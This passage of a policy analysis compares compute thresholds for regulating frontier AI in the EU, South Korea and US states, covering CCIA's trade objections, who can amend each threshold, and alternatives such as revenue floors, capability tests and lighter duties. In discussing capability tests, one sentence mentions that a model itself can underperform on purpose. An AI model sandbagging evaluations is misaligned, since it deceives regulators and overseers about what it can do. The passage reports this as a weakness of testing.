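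*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, as having systemic risk even though it was trained with only 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Upstage's Solar Open 2. This power makes a higher threshold less risky, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model below it. But developers of models below the threshold don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission would first have to learn that the model was dangerous.

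### Industry objections to the South Korean threshold

CCIA, an American trade association for technology companies, objected to the 10^26 threshold when South Korea's decree was still a draft. It conceded that the safety duties were "not onerous" and close to what companies already did voluntarily, but warned that they could fall mainly on American companies and spare Chinese and Korean ones, which might break South Korea's trade commitments to the United States. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took too little compute to be covered, though CCIA considers it as capable as models that would be.

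CCIA asked the ministry to judge systems by their abilities instead of their training compute. If the ministry kept the compute threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply the threshold only to base models, not fine-tuned versions, and to review it periodically with industry.

The trade complaint makes it harder for South Korea to raise its threshold later. If the frontier program brings a Korean model close to 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and the government then raises the threshold to 10^27, it would exempt its own developer while the largest American models stayed covered. The technical case for the change might be sound, but American companies could easily call it protectionism.

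ITIF wants to replace the threshold with tests of released models, especially in fields such as health care and finance, and wants the findings published. Testing in real use can find failures that laboratory tests miss, but it works poorly for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who can change each number

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change it | How | Changes so far |
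|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | European Commission | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block | None in the text of 27 July 2026 |
| EU, 10^23 | European Commission | New guidelines | Raised from 10^22 before publication |
| South Korea, 10^26 | The government | Presidential decree; a ministerial notice covers the criteria and counting method | None since the draft of September 2025 |
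| California, 10^26 | State legislature | New law; the Department of Technology reviews the definitions yearly and can recommend changes | None |
| New York, 10^26 | State legislature | New law | The March 2026 amendment changed the test for large developers |

Illinois also wrote 10^26 into its statute, in 2026.

The European procedure is the quickest way to make a binding change in the EU, because the Commission can act without reopening the whole Act. Article 51 lists more efficient hardware as one reason to amend the threshold. Heim and Koessler find this reason ambiguous, because cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold but don't change what a model above it can do. If the Commission wanted to spare newcomers, it would do better to rely on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which becomes more demanding as the most advanced models improve.

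The article sets no timetable. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to review the former American threshold at least every couple of months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state before it passed SB 53, also asked for thresholds that officials could readily update, but the legislature kept the power to change them for itself. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says governments should update the counting rules along with the thresholds. Changing the rules can matter as much as changing the threshold. If the Commission had counted K2-V2's recomputed results, the model's total would have risen from 6.3 to about 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

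South Korea's government can act the fastest. It can change the compute threshold by decree, and the science minister can narrow or widen the other criteria by notice. A bill before parliament would add a power to designate high-risk models.

### Other ways to ease the burden on latecomers

If the EU adopted revenue floors like those in the American state laws, they would exempt start-ups such as Upstage and Sarvam, but not SK Telecom, LG or Aramco. Revenue floors work badly for publicly funded developers such as TII and MBZUAI, which might have little revenue but are backed by a state that can easily pay for a compliance team.

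Capability tests look fairer than compute thresholds because they would exempt a weak model however much compute its training used. The EU already does something similar by letting a provider argue that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones. But Heim and Koessler list serious problems with tests as a general replacement for compute. Nobody can run them before training, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a company or even a model can underperform on purpose. Tests also take skilled staff, which small developers lack. Under some designs, they could only add to a latecomer's duties. The MAIAM proposal, for example, puts a model in the highest tier that any measure indicates, so a poor test score would not cancel a high compute total.

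Lighter duties at the existing thresholds seem more promising. Kumar and Manning suggest them, along with more staff for regulators, as an alternative to narrowing the rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) explains why this might work. If a threshold only makes developers register a model, setting it too low gives some companies a little extra paperwork, whereas rules that restrict a model's release need a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The EU could keep 10^25 FLOP as the point at which a developer notifies the Commission and shares basic test results, and apply the full duties only to models near the frontier or with worrying results. At a hypothetical salary of $150,000, one employee could handle the lighter duties for three years for $450,000, or 1–2% of the cost of a 10^25 run. The Commission would still learn about new models that it would miss under a higher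 threshold.

Governments could also pay for the testing. South Korea has an AI safety institute that could evaluate the national models, and the state already pays for much of their training. But the institute is under the science ministry, which chooses and funds the teams, so a foreign regulator might not trust its results. CCIA asked South Korea to accept compliance with equivalent foreign rules, but only for the duty to label AI products. If the EU and South Korea extended that idea to safety tests, a Korean developer could test its model once and use the results in both places.
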